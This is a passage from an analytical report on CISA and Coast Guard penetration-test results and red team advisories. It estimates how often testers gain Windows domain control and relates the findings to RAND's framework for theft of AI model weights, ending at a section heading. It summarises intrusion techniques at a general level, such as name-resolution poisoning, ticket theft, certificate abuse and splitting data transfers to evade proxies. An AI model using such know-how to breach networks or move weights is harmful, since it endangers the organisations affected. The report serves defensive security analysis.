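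Patch management has topped the list of findings every year since fiscal 2021. This is consistent with the evidence that assessors mostly rely on credentials, because a missing patch counts as a finding whether or not anyone exploits it, and most large networks are missing some patches.

### An estimate from the Coast Guard's assessments

The Coast Guard's figures for 2023 come closer to a rate of domain control than anything CISA or OMB has published. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command reports that its teams succeeded with name-resolution poisoning in 72% of assessments, which is consistent with 13 of 18. It says the credentials they captured included a domain administrator's "in most cases".

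Most of 13 means at least seven, so the teams captured a domain administrator's credentials by this one technique at seven to 13 of the 18 organisations, or 39% to 72%.

That isn't yet domain control, because poisoning normally yields a password hash that the teams still have to crack or relay. They cracked 60.1% of the hashes they collected that year. If administrators' passwords were as easy to crack as anyone else's, and the teams captured only one administrator's hash per organisation, cracking would have given them control of the domain at about four to eight of the 18 organisations (0.601 × 7 ≈ 4 and 0.601 × 13 ≈ 8), or roughly 23% to 43%.

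The real rate was probably a good deal higher. A team that captures several administrators' hashes needs to crack only one, and it can relay a login without cracking anything, as in route 4 at the healthcare organisation. It can also take control of the domain without poisoning. Several of the ways to do that are easier when organisations reuse administrator passwords across accounts, as U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found 41.1% did.

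On the other hand, administrators may choose better passwords than their colleagues. The Coast Guard's teams also start their internal tests with an ordinary login, which CISA's teams must first obtain. This advantage may not matter much, because CISA's team at the healthcare organisation found three separate ways to get one.

A reasonable guess is that a competent team working from inside the network for about a week would gain control of the whole domain at between half and nine-tenths of organisations like these. The lower end adds an allowance for other routes to the 23% to 43%. The upper end is close to the share of organisations where the Coast Guard cracked any hashes. Both ends are judgements based largely on 18 maritime organisations in a single year.

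Domain control also had limits. Some of the Coast Guard's tests included operational technology, the systems that run cranes, pumps and other machinery. The teams used poisoning to get into 42% of those networks, though they may have reached others by different means. That is well below the 72% of assessments in which poisoning worked at all. Separation between the office network and the machinery may explain part of the gap, although the teams often found that separation poor.

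### From outside to domain control

An outsider's chance of taking over a domain depends on the chance of getting into the network and the chance of gaining control once inside. An RVA tests these in separate weeks. The healthcare organisation passed the external test but failed the internal one in four different ways.

Let *p* be the share of organisations that a team can enter from outside, and *q* the share whose domain a team can take over from inside. The share that would fail both tests is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at least *p* + *q* − 1. If *p* is 0.5, the rough estimate for phishing alone, and *q* is 0.7, the middle of the range above, then between 20% and 50% of organisations would fail both. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, the share would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

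In practice they are probably related, since an organisation with little money or attention for security tends to be weak in both places. That would raise the share above 35%. The healthcare case is a reason not to assume the link is strong.

Both estimates are for short tests, and *p* rises with time for an intruder who can keep trying. As *p* approaches 1, the share of organisations that lose their domain approaches *q*. The network's defences against someone already inside therefore matter most against a persistent attacker, but the only public evidence on them is one detailed case and a handful of indirect figures.

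## What happened when CISA attacked covertly for months?

The best public evidence on persistent intruders comes from CISA's red team assessments, in which a team starts from outside the network, hides from the defenders and keeps going for months. CISA has described five of these assessments in four advisories. The teams gained domain control at all five organisations, although at one they did so only after the organisation had given them a foothold.

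In a standard test, a few people at the organisation, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about it and name the "sensitive business systems" that the team should try to reach. Other staff don't know, including those in the security operations centre, who watch the network for intruders. Towards the end, the team deliberately makes its activity easier to detect to see whether anyone reacts.

CISA (2023) described the first of these tests, at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. In 2024 CISA published two more advisories, one on a federal civilian agency and one on an infrastructure organisation that runs industrial equipment. It published the fourth in August 2026, on a government body and a water utility that it had tested at the same time. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, calls such reports rare.

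| Organisation | Advisory | How the team got in | Domain control | Sensitive systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site operator | February 2023 | Phishing | Yes | Neither of two targets, but workstations next to both |
| Federal agency | July 2024 | Unpatched web server; separately, phishing | Yes | Several of the most valuable, plus a partner organisation |
| Industrial operator | November 2024 | A back door that someone else had left on a web server | Yes | Some, including a dashboard for industrial equipment, but not the equipment itself |
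| Government body | August 2026 | Phishing from an internal address | Yes | Business systems and cloud resources |
| Water utility | August 2026 | Phishing, which the defenders contained; then access from the host | Yes, from the access it was given | Business systems and cloud resources, up to the edge of the industrial network |

The multi-site operator and the industrial operator both asked CISA to test them, and each test lasted about three months. The federal agency didn't ask for its test, but the law lets CISA test civilian agencies without notice. CISA attacked the agency covertly for about five months in 2023, then spent another three working openly with its defenders.

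### Getting in

In all five tests, at least one employee did what a phishing email asked. At the multi-site operator, the team emailed seven people, exchanged messages with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. The meeting page offered a malicious file, and two of the seven ran it. The team used their computers to read the directory and found that several ordinary employees had administrator rights on an important server. It then sent similar emails to those employees, and one fell for one too.

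Two of the seven people CISA emailed ran the file, while the Coast Guard's bulk mailings produced about one set of credentials for every 138 emails. Seven people are too few to give a reliable success rate, and running a file is not the same as typing in a password. But the gap is what one would expect if personal, carefully researched emails work much better than mass ones.

CISA's team resorted to phishing because it found nothing easy to exploit on the more than three million internet addresses that the operator had put in scope.

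At the industrial operator, the team worked in the reverse order. One of 13 recipients ran two malicious files, but a technical control the team hadn't known about kept the team out. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who knows about it run commands on a web server. Someone taking part in the organisation's scheme for reporting security flaws had probably left it there.

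CISA learned afterwards that the organisation's security staff had warned management about the outdated software on that server, and that management had accepted the risk. The staff later put a filter in front of the software but set it to monitor traffic without blocking it.

The federal agency had left a known flaw in a web server unpatched for three months. According to CISA, the team used that flaw to get into a part of the network that ran Solaris, a Unix operating system, but didn't get any passwords for the Windows part. The team got into the Windows part separately, through one employee who opened a phishing payload.

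IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the team first used default passwords to log in to a web application at the government body. The application let the team send email from an internal address, and those emails gave the team access to four workstations.

### From a foothold to the domain

Once inside, the red teams relied on the same kinds of weakness as the RVA teams. At the multi-site operator and the industrial operator, the team took over a server with a Windows setting that makes it keep the login tickets of every account that connects. The team then made a domain controller connect to that server and used the controller's ticket to copy password hashes from the directory. Few servers need the setting, but CISA counted 52 recently active machines with it at the multi-site operator and 42 at the industrial operator.

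At the federal agency, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in an open folder. Two of the passwords were for powerful service accounts and had not been changed in more than eight years. The team used them to reach a machine that administrators used to manage the servers, waited for a domain administrator to log in there, and took over that person's session. At the government body, the team took over the domain through the certificate service, which issued certificates in other people's names, as the healthcare organisation's had.

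CISA doesn't report using a previously unknown software flaw at any of the first three organisations. The teams presumably had the skill to look for one, but they didn't need one.

At the multi-site operator, the team copied the secret that the domain uses to protect its login tickets, which let them forge a ticket for almost anyone. The operator hadn't changed that secret for over a decade, so a real thief could have kept a copy and come back years later, even if every employee had changed their password.

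A breach can also spread to other organisations. The federal agency's directory trusted those of several partner agencies. The team followed one of these links to a partner and then moved on to a second, where it cracked the password of a powerful service account and gained access to a machine. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such paths, partly because the networks have different owners and the legal agreements don't cover them.

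### What held after the domain had fallen

CISA's team took control of the domains at both the multi-site operator and the federal agency without either noticing, but it got much further at the agency. There it confirmed that it could reach several high-value assets and the systems that control access to everything else. None of the servers it reached had any noticeable extra protection, so controlling the domain was enough to reach them.

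The multi-site operator kept its two most sensitive systems on separate networks, and the people who ran them worked on machines with their own firewalls. The team took over three workstations next to those systems but reached neither system. One required a second login factor, which the team didn't have. The team had a plan for reaching the other that CISA considered workable, but time ran out.

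The second factor is the clearest example of a control that worked, but the team encountered it late in the test and had no time to try ways around it. The team also believed it could have reached any system those employees used by taking over connections already open on their machines. The test is better evidence that the second factor slowed the team than that it would have kept out an intruder with another three months.

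At the industrial operator, the team never found a way into the network that contained the industrial devices. It got into a database of readings from the devices and could have falsified the readings. It also opened a dashboard for the equipment, using login details from an employee's home folder. The team then took over workstations that administrators sometimes used on other, more sensitive networks, and waited several weeks for someone to connect one there. If anyone did, the team received no signal from the workstation.

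Some other controls worked but had gaps beside them:

- The multi-site operator had strong passwords on its service accounts. The team obtained hashes for 610 of them and cracked none, whereas the Coast Guard cracked about half of the hashes it captured. This slowed the team down, but it found a way to the domain that needed no cracking.
- The federal agency had a system for managing identities that blocked pass the hash and pass the ticket. Some powerful accounts weren't enrolled in it, so the team used those.
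- The agency's Solaris and Windows networks didn't share logins, which kept the team out of the Windows part until the phishing succeeded.

These cases fit the earlier point that a control makes much difference only if it blocks most of the ways an attacker could complete a step. An attacker has fewer ways into a sensitive system with its own network and second factor than into a whole domain, which is probably why the team got stuck at the sensitive systems and not earlier.

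### What the defenders noticed

The multi-site operator never noticed the team during the covert phase. At the other organisations, security software detected some of the activity, but in most cases nobody acted on it.

At the federal agency, security software on individual machines quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but the defenders didn't always check those alerts as part of their daily routine. The agency's system administrators also spotted strange traffic from the Solaris servers and investigated it for weeks without the security operations centre ever hearing about it. The red team found out about the investigation because it was on the machines the administrators were searching. It moved its tools to another folder, switched to a different outside server and carried on.

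CISA's statement that its team "remained undetected" throughout the covert phase is a little too strong, because the target agency's forensics staff wrote a report on the first break-in at the web server. But they treated it as a problem with a few vulnerable machines and didn't ask where the intruder might have gone next, which limited the value of detecting it.

The industrial operator's software blocked the phishing payload and raised an alert, but nobody read the alert. If someone had, the organisation would have known it was under attack before the team found the web shell.

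At the government body, the red team got into the security staff's mailboxes to find out whether anyone had noticed it. The staff were receiving low- and medium-severity alerts about the team's activity but not responding to them. According to Starks, CISA blamed poor communication between departments and thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious than the real ones.

Losing the domain can also let an intruder read the defenders' email or watch their searches, and so know when to move. Some of the federal agency's staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the compromised domain. CISA advises defenders to use a separate channel for such discussions.

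The water utility did much better. Three of its employees clicked on the malicious link, and the security staff cut off their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then switched to an "assume breach" model, in which the utility's trusted agents gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team took control of the domain and reached sensitive systems before the defenders caught it again, at a gateway to the industrial network.

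eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* makes clear that the domain fell only after that switch. The utility's result therefore resembles that of the healthcare RVA, with good defences against the first intrusion and weak ones behind them. What protected it was people who responded within minutes, and that protection depends on their catching every attempt.

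The industrial operator is harder to judge. Over several weeks, its defenders shut down the team's access until it controlled only four machines. They also noticed that someone was using a powerful login key at unusual times. But they had started looking because CISA told the organisation about the web shell, which CISA considered too dangerous to leave open, and a real intruder would not have given that warning.

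The test was also artificial in a way that favored the team. The trusted agents and the team eventually agreed that the defenders would stand down and only report what they saw. The team had already reached some sensitive systems by then, but part of its later progress may have depended on the agreement.

CISA had warned the federal agency about its unpatched web server too. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and didn't examine the affected servers thoroughly. In the meantime, code for exploiting the flaw became public. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it, but doesn't say whether this was at the agency or elsewhere.

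### Alarms the team set off on purpose

In the second phase of the tests at the multi-site and industrial operators, the team took 13 actions that should provoke a response, such as creating a new domain administrator or running fake ransomware.

The multi-site operator didn't react to 10 of the 13 actions, including when the team locked several administrators out of their accounts. In the other three cases, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, four employees reported the fake ransomware, and the defenders isolated a machine that was copying the directory. Only the last was a response by the security staff to something they had detected themselves.

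The industrial operator reacted to more of them, but its defenders were already dealing with an incident. Several of the reactions were also automatic. For example, a rule removed a new account's administrator rights without alerting anyone. Someone had turned off the organisation's alert for new domain administrators, but it worked once staff turned it back on.

Of these actions, the transfer of one gigabyte of fake sensitive data to an outside computer is the most relevant to the theft of a large file. The multi-site operator didn't react to it. At the industrial operator, a proxy (a server that relays web traffic) probably blocked the first attempt, but the data got out when the team split it into pieces of 100 megabytes. Some hours later the organisation cut off the machine and blocked the address it was using. There was a similar but unplanned test at the federal agency, where a bug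 in one of the team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon and the agency's security tools didn't flag it as unusual.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, 125 times the 8 gigabytes that went unnoticed. These incidents show that a few gigabytes can leave an ordinary network before anyone stops them. They are weaker evidence that a terabyte could, because moving that much data would take longer or use much more of the connection, giving defenders more chances to notice it.

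### What the extra months bought

Gaining domain control doesn't seem to take months. At the industrial operator, the team took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in, even though it was trying to stay hidden. The RVA team at the healthcare organisation gained domain control by four routes in one week.

The extra time helped more at the beginning and the end. In an RVA, the team has only a week to get in. With more time, the team could look for another way in when phishing failed at the industrial operator. At the multi-site operator, it could use what it learned from the first two victims to choose the third.

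After taking control of the domain, the red teams had time to study the organisation. They read network diagrams, worked out from job titles who ran the sensitive systems, and found those people's computers. An intruder looking for one particular file in a large organisation would have to do the same work, which the RVA charts barely cover.

The teams also had time to wait for other people to act, such as the domain administrator who logged in at the federal agency. Waiting didn't always work, as with the workstations that never connected back to the teams from another network.

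Three months of covert work is worth less than six times as much as a two-week RVA, because hiding is slow and the teams spent part of their time replacing access they had lost or might lose. They also ran out of time at both the multi-site operator and the industrial operator. Volt Typhoon spent nine months inside the water utility mentioned earlier, which is longer than CISA's longest covert phase.

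### Why five cases give no rate

If CISA had chosen these five organisations at random, five takeovers out of five would suggest a true rate of at least 55%, because a lower rate would produce that result less than one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If the takeover at the water utility is not counted, because the team needed the host's help, the result is four out of five and the same calculation gives a minimum of about a third.

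But CISA didn't choose these five tests at random. It publishes an advisory when it thinks others can learn from the case, and it coordinated with the organisation concerned on at least the first three. An advisory about a test in which the team made no progress would be short and not very useful. If CISA had carried out 50 red team assessments and taken over the domain in only ten, it could still have published these five. It doesn't state in the first three advisories how many tests it has done, so readers can't correct for the selection.

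One remark by CISA, in the advisory on the industrial operator, refers to the unpublished tests. CISA writes that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual" for most of its red team engagements, and that defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively are rare. By "access" CISA probably meant something close to domain control, because the remark comes just after the account of how the team copied the administrators' password hashes. But the word could mean much less, since any employee can read the directory. If CISA did mean domain control, the remark would fit the earlier estimate of between half and nine-tenths from inside, without narrowing it.

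The cases show that a team using mostly known methods can take over the domain of an organisation that invests in security without being noticed. The multi-site operator is the best evidence. It had regular penetration tests and acted on the results, its internet-facing systems were in good order, and CISA called its security "mature". But some ordinary employees had administrator rights on a critical server, and the team needed only one of them to take over the domain.

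The same case also shows that domain control doesn't always give attackers access to the most valuable systems within three months. For someone protecting a single file, that is more encouraging than anything in the RVA charts, but it rests on one organisation and a test that ended while the team still had ideas to try.

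## How far do the results generalise?

CISA chose which red team cases to publish, but its yearly RVA results cover 457 assessments, including those where the host did well. On its overview page, CISA warns that the sample is too small to treat the results as *base rates*, meaning the share of organisations in general that a competent attacker could break into by a given method. A bigger problem is that the hosts may be unusual or the tests may differ too much from real attacks, in which case even thousands of tests would give the wrong base rate.

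### Sampling error

In fiscal 2019, phishing links worked at 20 of 44 organisations, a share of 0.455. If CISA had drawn the 44 at random from a much larger population, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.455 × 0.545 / 44) ≈ 0.075.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 31% to 60%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 32% to 60%.

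For a share near one half, the margin of error falls from about 15 percentage points with 44 assessments to 8 with the 143 from fiscal 2023 and 5 with all 457. But readers can't benefit from the larger samples, because after fiscal 2019 CISA published shares of recorded successes instead of shares of assessments.

The 327 initial-access successes in fiscal 2023 are not independent observations. Several came from the same network, and a badly run network is likely to be vulnerable to several techniques. The Coast Guard does publish the share of assessments in which each technique worked, but its samples are small. Phishing worked in 12 of its 18 assessments in 2023, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 84%.

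### Who gets tested

Most of the organisations CISA assesses volunteer, which could bias the results either way. An organisation that asks for a test may care more about security than its peers, and so have a stronger network. But it may have a weaker one if it asks because it has had a security scare, or because it can't afford a commercial test and CISA's is free.

Selection can matter as much as sampling error. Suppose organisations vulnerable to phishing links were *k* times as likely to end up in CISA's sample as the rest. The odds in the sample would then be *k* times the odds in the population. The fiscal 2019 result corresponds to odds of 20 to 24, or 0.83:

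- If *k* is 2, the true odds are 0.42, which means that 29% of all organisations were vulnerable.
- If *k* is ½, the true odds are 1.67, and 63% were vulnerable.

That range is slightly wider than the sampling interval, and more tests would not narrow it. The same calculation gives a range of 54% to 82% for the earlier guess that a team inside a network takes over the domain about 70% of the time. So even if weak networks were twice as likely to get a test, such a team would still take over the domain in more than half of all networks, and only a stronger selection effect would overturn the conclusion.

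The waiting list is a reason to think that *k* is below 1. According to *Cybersecurity Assessments Summary*, an undated overview of CISA's services, organisations waited 9 to 15 months for an RVA. One that plans that far ahead is probably better organised than average, and it has time to fix security problems before the team arrives.

An organisation waiting for an RVA can also use CISA's other services. The same overview lists a continuous scanning service that starts within two or three days. According to CISA's *Vulnerability Scanning* (2023), each participant receives a weekly report with recommended fixes. CISA doesn't publish how many of the organisations in the RVA sample were already receiving these reports. If many were, the internet-facing systems in the sample had fewer known flaws than those of the average organisation.

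CISA also prioritises some operators because of their importance. These tend to be larger organisations, which can afford more security staff but also have more machines and accounts to look after. It is hard to say whether this makes them easier or harder to breach than smaller organisations.

CISA does say that it manages its queues so that the data represent the nation's diversity. But the same sentence appears in the fact sheets for both the RVA and the scanning service, so it looks like standard wording rather than a description of how the agency samples hosts for RVAs. In any case, a diverse sample isn't necessarily representative. If three hospitals, three ports and three county governments all volunteered for testing, the sample would be diverse but still biased towards organisations that volunteer.

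### A changing mix

CISA doesn't publish how many assessments it makes in each sector, which makes trends particularly unreliable. Suppose phishing works at 30% of federal agencies and 60% of utilities. If CISA tests equal numbers of each one year, the overall rate is 45%. If four-fifths of the organisations it tests the next year are utilities, the rate rises to 54%, even though no organisation has become weaker.

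The effect of adding the Coast Guard's assessments in fiscal 2022 is easier to estimate. The Coast Guard made 18 assessments in calendar 2023, about an eighth of the fiscal 2023 total. At that weight, even a 30-point difference between its results and CISA's would change a combined percentage by less than four points.

The effect on counts can be larger, because the Coast Guard recorded 23 findings for valid accounts in those 18 assessments. If the Coast Guard contributed the same numbers in fiscal 2022 and CISA's own teams stayed at their fiscal 2021 rate of 0.63 successes per assessment, the combined rate would have risen to about 0.72. The actual rate was 0.93, so adding the Coast Guard's assessments might explain about a third of that year's rise.

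### How the test conditions affect the results

| Condition | Likely effect on the measured success |
|---|---|
| The host has given permission | Lower if the host prepares; higher if defenders recognise the test and leave the team alone |
| The team has one week outside and one week inside | Lower, especially for entry from outside |
| The team must not cause damage and avoids malware | Lower, especially for software exploits |
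| The team does not want to take much data | Lower for exfiltration |
| The internal test starts inside the network | Much higher if read as an outsider's result; no bias if read as the result of an attack from inside |

The deadline matters less when the assessments are compared with typical intrusions than when they are compared with espionage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of the yearly report by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives 14 days as the median time that intruders spent in a network before they were discovered in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT staff. A week of internal testing is therefore about half as long as the typical intrusion that Mandiant investigates, but a small fraction of a typical spying operation.

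CISA's teams are banned from causing damage, which makes them very different from ransomware gangs, who make money by disabling systems. Spies, however, have their own reasons to avoid disruption, and in its fiscal 2023 analysis CISA compares its teams' restraint with that of Chinese espionage groups. A thief who wants to copy a file unnoticed would accept much the same limits as the teams, except the one on how much data to take.

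Permission is the only condition in the table that could plausibly affect the results in either direction. At the water utility that CISA's red team attacked covertly, the security staff cut off three infected workstations within 20 minutes. Defenders who know that an authorised test is under way have less reason to do that, and CISA's charts don't show how often the hosts' staff intervened.

The external results are probably too low for a patient intruder, while the internal results could be too high or too low, depending mainly on how actively the defenders resisted.

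### How real intruders get in

Incident data offer a partial check, because they come from real attackers, who face none of these restrictions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The telecoms company Verizon compiles another yearly report from many contributors, and its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

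| Way in | RVAs, fiscal 2023 | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | 5% to 9% | 32% | 31% |
| Valid or stolen credentials | 41% | 9% | 13% |
| Email phishing | 37% to 42% | 6% | – |
| Voice phishing | – | 11% | – |
| Access from an earlier break-in | – | 10% | – |

The RVA column gives shares of recorded successes. The Mandiant figures come from SecurityWeek. Verizon's 31% comes from its press release, Verizon (2026), and the 13% from Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

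The order is almost reversed, with exploited flaws the most common way in for real intruders but a minor one for the assessors. The highest share in the RVA series is the 11.8% that CISA reported for fiscal 2020. That figure is consistent with six successes out of 51, a sample so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%, which is still well short of a third.

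Double counting and logins from inside the network inflate the RVA figure for valid accounts, but they can't explain the gap. Even if all 135 valid-account successes were removed from the fiscal 2023 count, exploited applications would make up only 8% to 16% of the remaining 192.

Timing explains part of the difference between Verizon's ranking and CISA's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that Verizon's share for exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in a single year, and that this was the first edition in 19 years in which stolen credentials did not rank first. So during the years of the RVAs, Verizon, like CISA, ranked credentials ahead of exploits. Mandiant's ranking differed even then, because exploits have led its list for six years in a row.

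A more basic reason is that many criminals can choose their targets, while assessors are assigned theirs. Suppose that in any week one organisation in 50 has a flaw in an internet-facing system that an outsider could exploit. A team that assesses 50 organisations for a week each will find about one such flaw. A gang that scans 50,000 organisations in one week will find about 1,000, and can ignore the rest. Exploits will therefore account for most of the gang's break-ins, even though they would fail against 98% of organisations.

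For an attacker who wants one particular organisation, the assessors' position is the closer match, except that this attacker can wait. If the chance of an exploitable flaw is 2% each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one during a year is

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65.

In practice the weeks are not independent. The same careless organisations tend to be exposed repeatedly, so the figure for a careful one would be lower. The example still shows how a route that rarely works in a one-week test can work well for an attacker who keeps watching.

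Real attackers also use flaws that the assessors would not have found. CISA's fiscal 2023 analysis describes how the Chinese group UNC4841 took data through a flaw in Barracuda's email security appliances between October 2022 and May 2023. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were using it before the manufacturer knew about it. An RVA team that tested an organisation with one of these appliances that winter would almost certainly have reported nothing wrong with the appliance.

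Incident data are biased too. They omit break-ins that nobody noticed, and Mandiant's percentages cover only the investigations in which it could identify the way in (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). An intruder who logs in with a real password leaves fewer traces than one who exploits a server, so Mandiant's 9% for stolen credentials is probably too low. But if credentials were used as often as exploits, investigators would have had to identify them less than a third as often (9/32 ≈ 0.28), and it seems unlikely that missed cases explain the whole gap.

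The figures for phishing differ for a simpler reason. The assessors send phishing emails as a standard part of the test, while real attackers have been moving to phone calls, which let them adapt to the victim's answers. CISA's fiscal 2023 chart has no entry for phone calls, so the RVAs probably miss this growing kind of deception.

The assessments also miss the trade in access. In a tenth of Mandiant's cases, the attackers used an earlier break-in, often because one group had got in and passed the access to another. The nearest category in the RVA results is the abuse of a trusted relationship, such as a supplier's connection, which CISA lists at 0.92% for fiscal 2023, or three successes. That figure is low mostly because assessment teams normally aren't allowed to attack a host's suppliers.

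For these reasons, the RVA percentages can't be used as shares of real attacks, though Cybersecurity Dive and other outlets used them that way. The 41% for valid accounts is about three times Verizon's latest figure and more than four times Mandiant's. The incident data don't provide base rates either, because they leave out failed attempts. Exploits' 32% share of investigated break-ins therefore doesn't show how likely an attack with an exploit is to succeed.

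### The case for using the data anyway

The RVAs do include the networks that testers failed to breach. Over five years CISA, later with the Coast Guard, tested up to 457 organisations (fewer if some were tested more than once) and classified the results using one set of terms. An earlier CISA fact sheet describes a "standard, repeatable methodology" with 10 days of testing, which matches the later two-week format. Reports from many commercial testers, each with its own methods and definitions, would be harder to interpret.

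The assessments are only partly consistent, because hosts agree on different scopes and CISA's recording practices changed. But the broad findings recurred. CISA observed in its analyses of fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2023 that many organisations had the same weaknesses. In the 2020 analysis, it also concluded that a capable attacker might therefore succeed against many agencies in several sectors. If the results depended heavily on which organisations asked for a test, the common weaknesses would probably have changed more as the number of hosts grew from 37 to 143.

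The findings about what happens inside a network probably generalise best. Pass the hash, Kerberoasting and name-resolution poisoning exploit features of Windows and Active Directory that work the same way in a hospital as in a port. Their success depends on each organisation's settings and passwords, but they recur across sectors, which suggests that poor settings are common wherever organisations use Windows and Active Directory.

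Entry rates generalise less well, because they depend on how long the attacker tries, who the staff are and which flaws were recently discovered. Year-to-year changes are the least reliable, because the hosts, the testers and the counting method all changed during the series.

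## Which routes to model weights do the findings bear on?

An RVA shows how far a small team can get by breaking into a network. Someone who wants an AI model's weights could also break in, or could bribe an employee, tamper with a supplier's software or plug a doctored cable into an office computer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, lists 38 such routes, or weight-theft vectors. It also sorts attackers into five classes and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each vector.

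### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND defines its operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
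| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so even a skilled gang falls into OC1 or OC2 when it launches the same attack on thousands of companies and spends little on each. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have a state's help, such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications.

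Each class can do everything the classes below it can. OC3 is unusual in combining outside hackers with insiders, such as a senior researcher who has little hacking skill but extensive access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment.

### How RAND rated the vectors

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. It then scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

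RAND's assumptions affect how these scores compare with RVA results. RAND assumed that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available defences, which it calls security level 1 (SL1). An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, but running code on a random office computer with no useful permissions doesn't count. The score also includes the chance that the attacker is willing to go ahead and can complete any earlier steps the attack depends on.

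The scores are rough midpoints of expert opinion, not measurements. RAND is also slightly inconsistent about whose chances they describe. A note under the table refers to an arbitrary attacker from the class, while the explanation beside it refers to the most capable one. The difference matters most in OC3, which includes both insiders and criminal gangs, because they are good at different things.

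The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and the weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about physical entry, supply chains, the recruitment of insiders, and what states can do. The RVA results therefore help most where the experts already agreed. RAND also thinks its scores may be too low, partly because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

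### Revisions and successors

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), the second RAND study, extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It reprints the five classes unchanged and lists 44 vectors, six of them new, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that even OC1 attackers could feasibly use exposed credentials, misconfigurations, social engineering and compromised software suppliers. The supply-chain rating looks higher than in 2024, when those vectors scored only 1 for OC1, but the two are hard to compare. A secret that fits into a short conversation is easier to steal than terabytes of weights. The experts also rated each vector only as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. They present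 their work as an addition to the 2024 framework, not a replacement.

The other successors deal mainly with defence. RAND had proposed five security levels, numbered to match the classes of attacker they are meant to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into a standard for AI data centres. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants working towards the same goal. The think tank IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

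The 2024 scores are therefore still the ones to use for weights, although they describe what was feasible in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable, which would raise the scores for OC1 and OC2 first.

### Which class does an RVA team resemble?

An RVA team is closest to OC2, though its members are probably more skilled than that class requires. CISA doesn't publish the size of its teams, but four people working for two weeks would put in eight person-weeks. One person working for several weeks, as in OC2, puts in perhaps four person-weeks, and ten people working for four months, as in OC3, put in about 170. CISA would need a team of about 85 to match that in two weeks.

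The cost is also closer to OC2. RAND's budget for OC4 comes to $100,000 per person per year. At that rate, four people working for two weeks would cost about $15,000, slightly above the limit for OC2 and far below the $1 million for OC3.

In the healthcare assessment, CISA used publicly available tools such as Responder, Impacket and Certipy, and the only software flaw it exploited had been known since 2017. But CISA says its attack paths require specialised expertise, which fits the experienced professionals of OC3 better than a lone generalist.

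The RVA team's biggest advantage over OC2 is its week of internal testing. RAND's outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start with no access, while the host lets the RVA team into its network. The team still isn't equivalent to an OC3 insider. At the healthcare organisation, it had more skill than a typical insider but much less access, because it started with a network connection and no account.

The rules and the deadline make the team weaker than OC2 in other ways. An OC2 attacker has several weeks to get in instead of one, can use malware freely, and can pass a victim's second login factor to the real website, a technique that CISA's procedures excluded at the time. The external results are therefore a low estimate of an OC2 attacker's success at getting in. The internal results show roughly what an OC2 attacker could do after getting a foothold.

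CISA's red teams are closer to OC3, since they work covertly for months. They are probably at the lower end of that class, because RAND gives OC3 a 4 for finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and CISA doesn't report that its red teams did so in any of the first three published cases.

Neither service imitates a state. But each class includes the abilities of those below it, so OC4 and OC5 attackers would also be able to breach any network that an RVA team breaches. A good RVA result is only weak evidence that a network could keep out a state, because a state has abilities that an RVA team lacks.

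### Vectors that the RVAs inform

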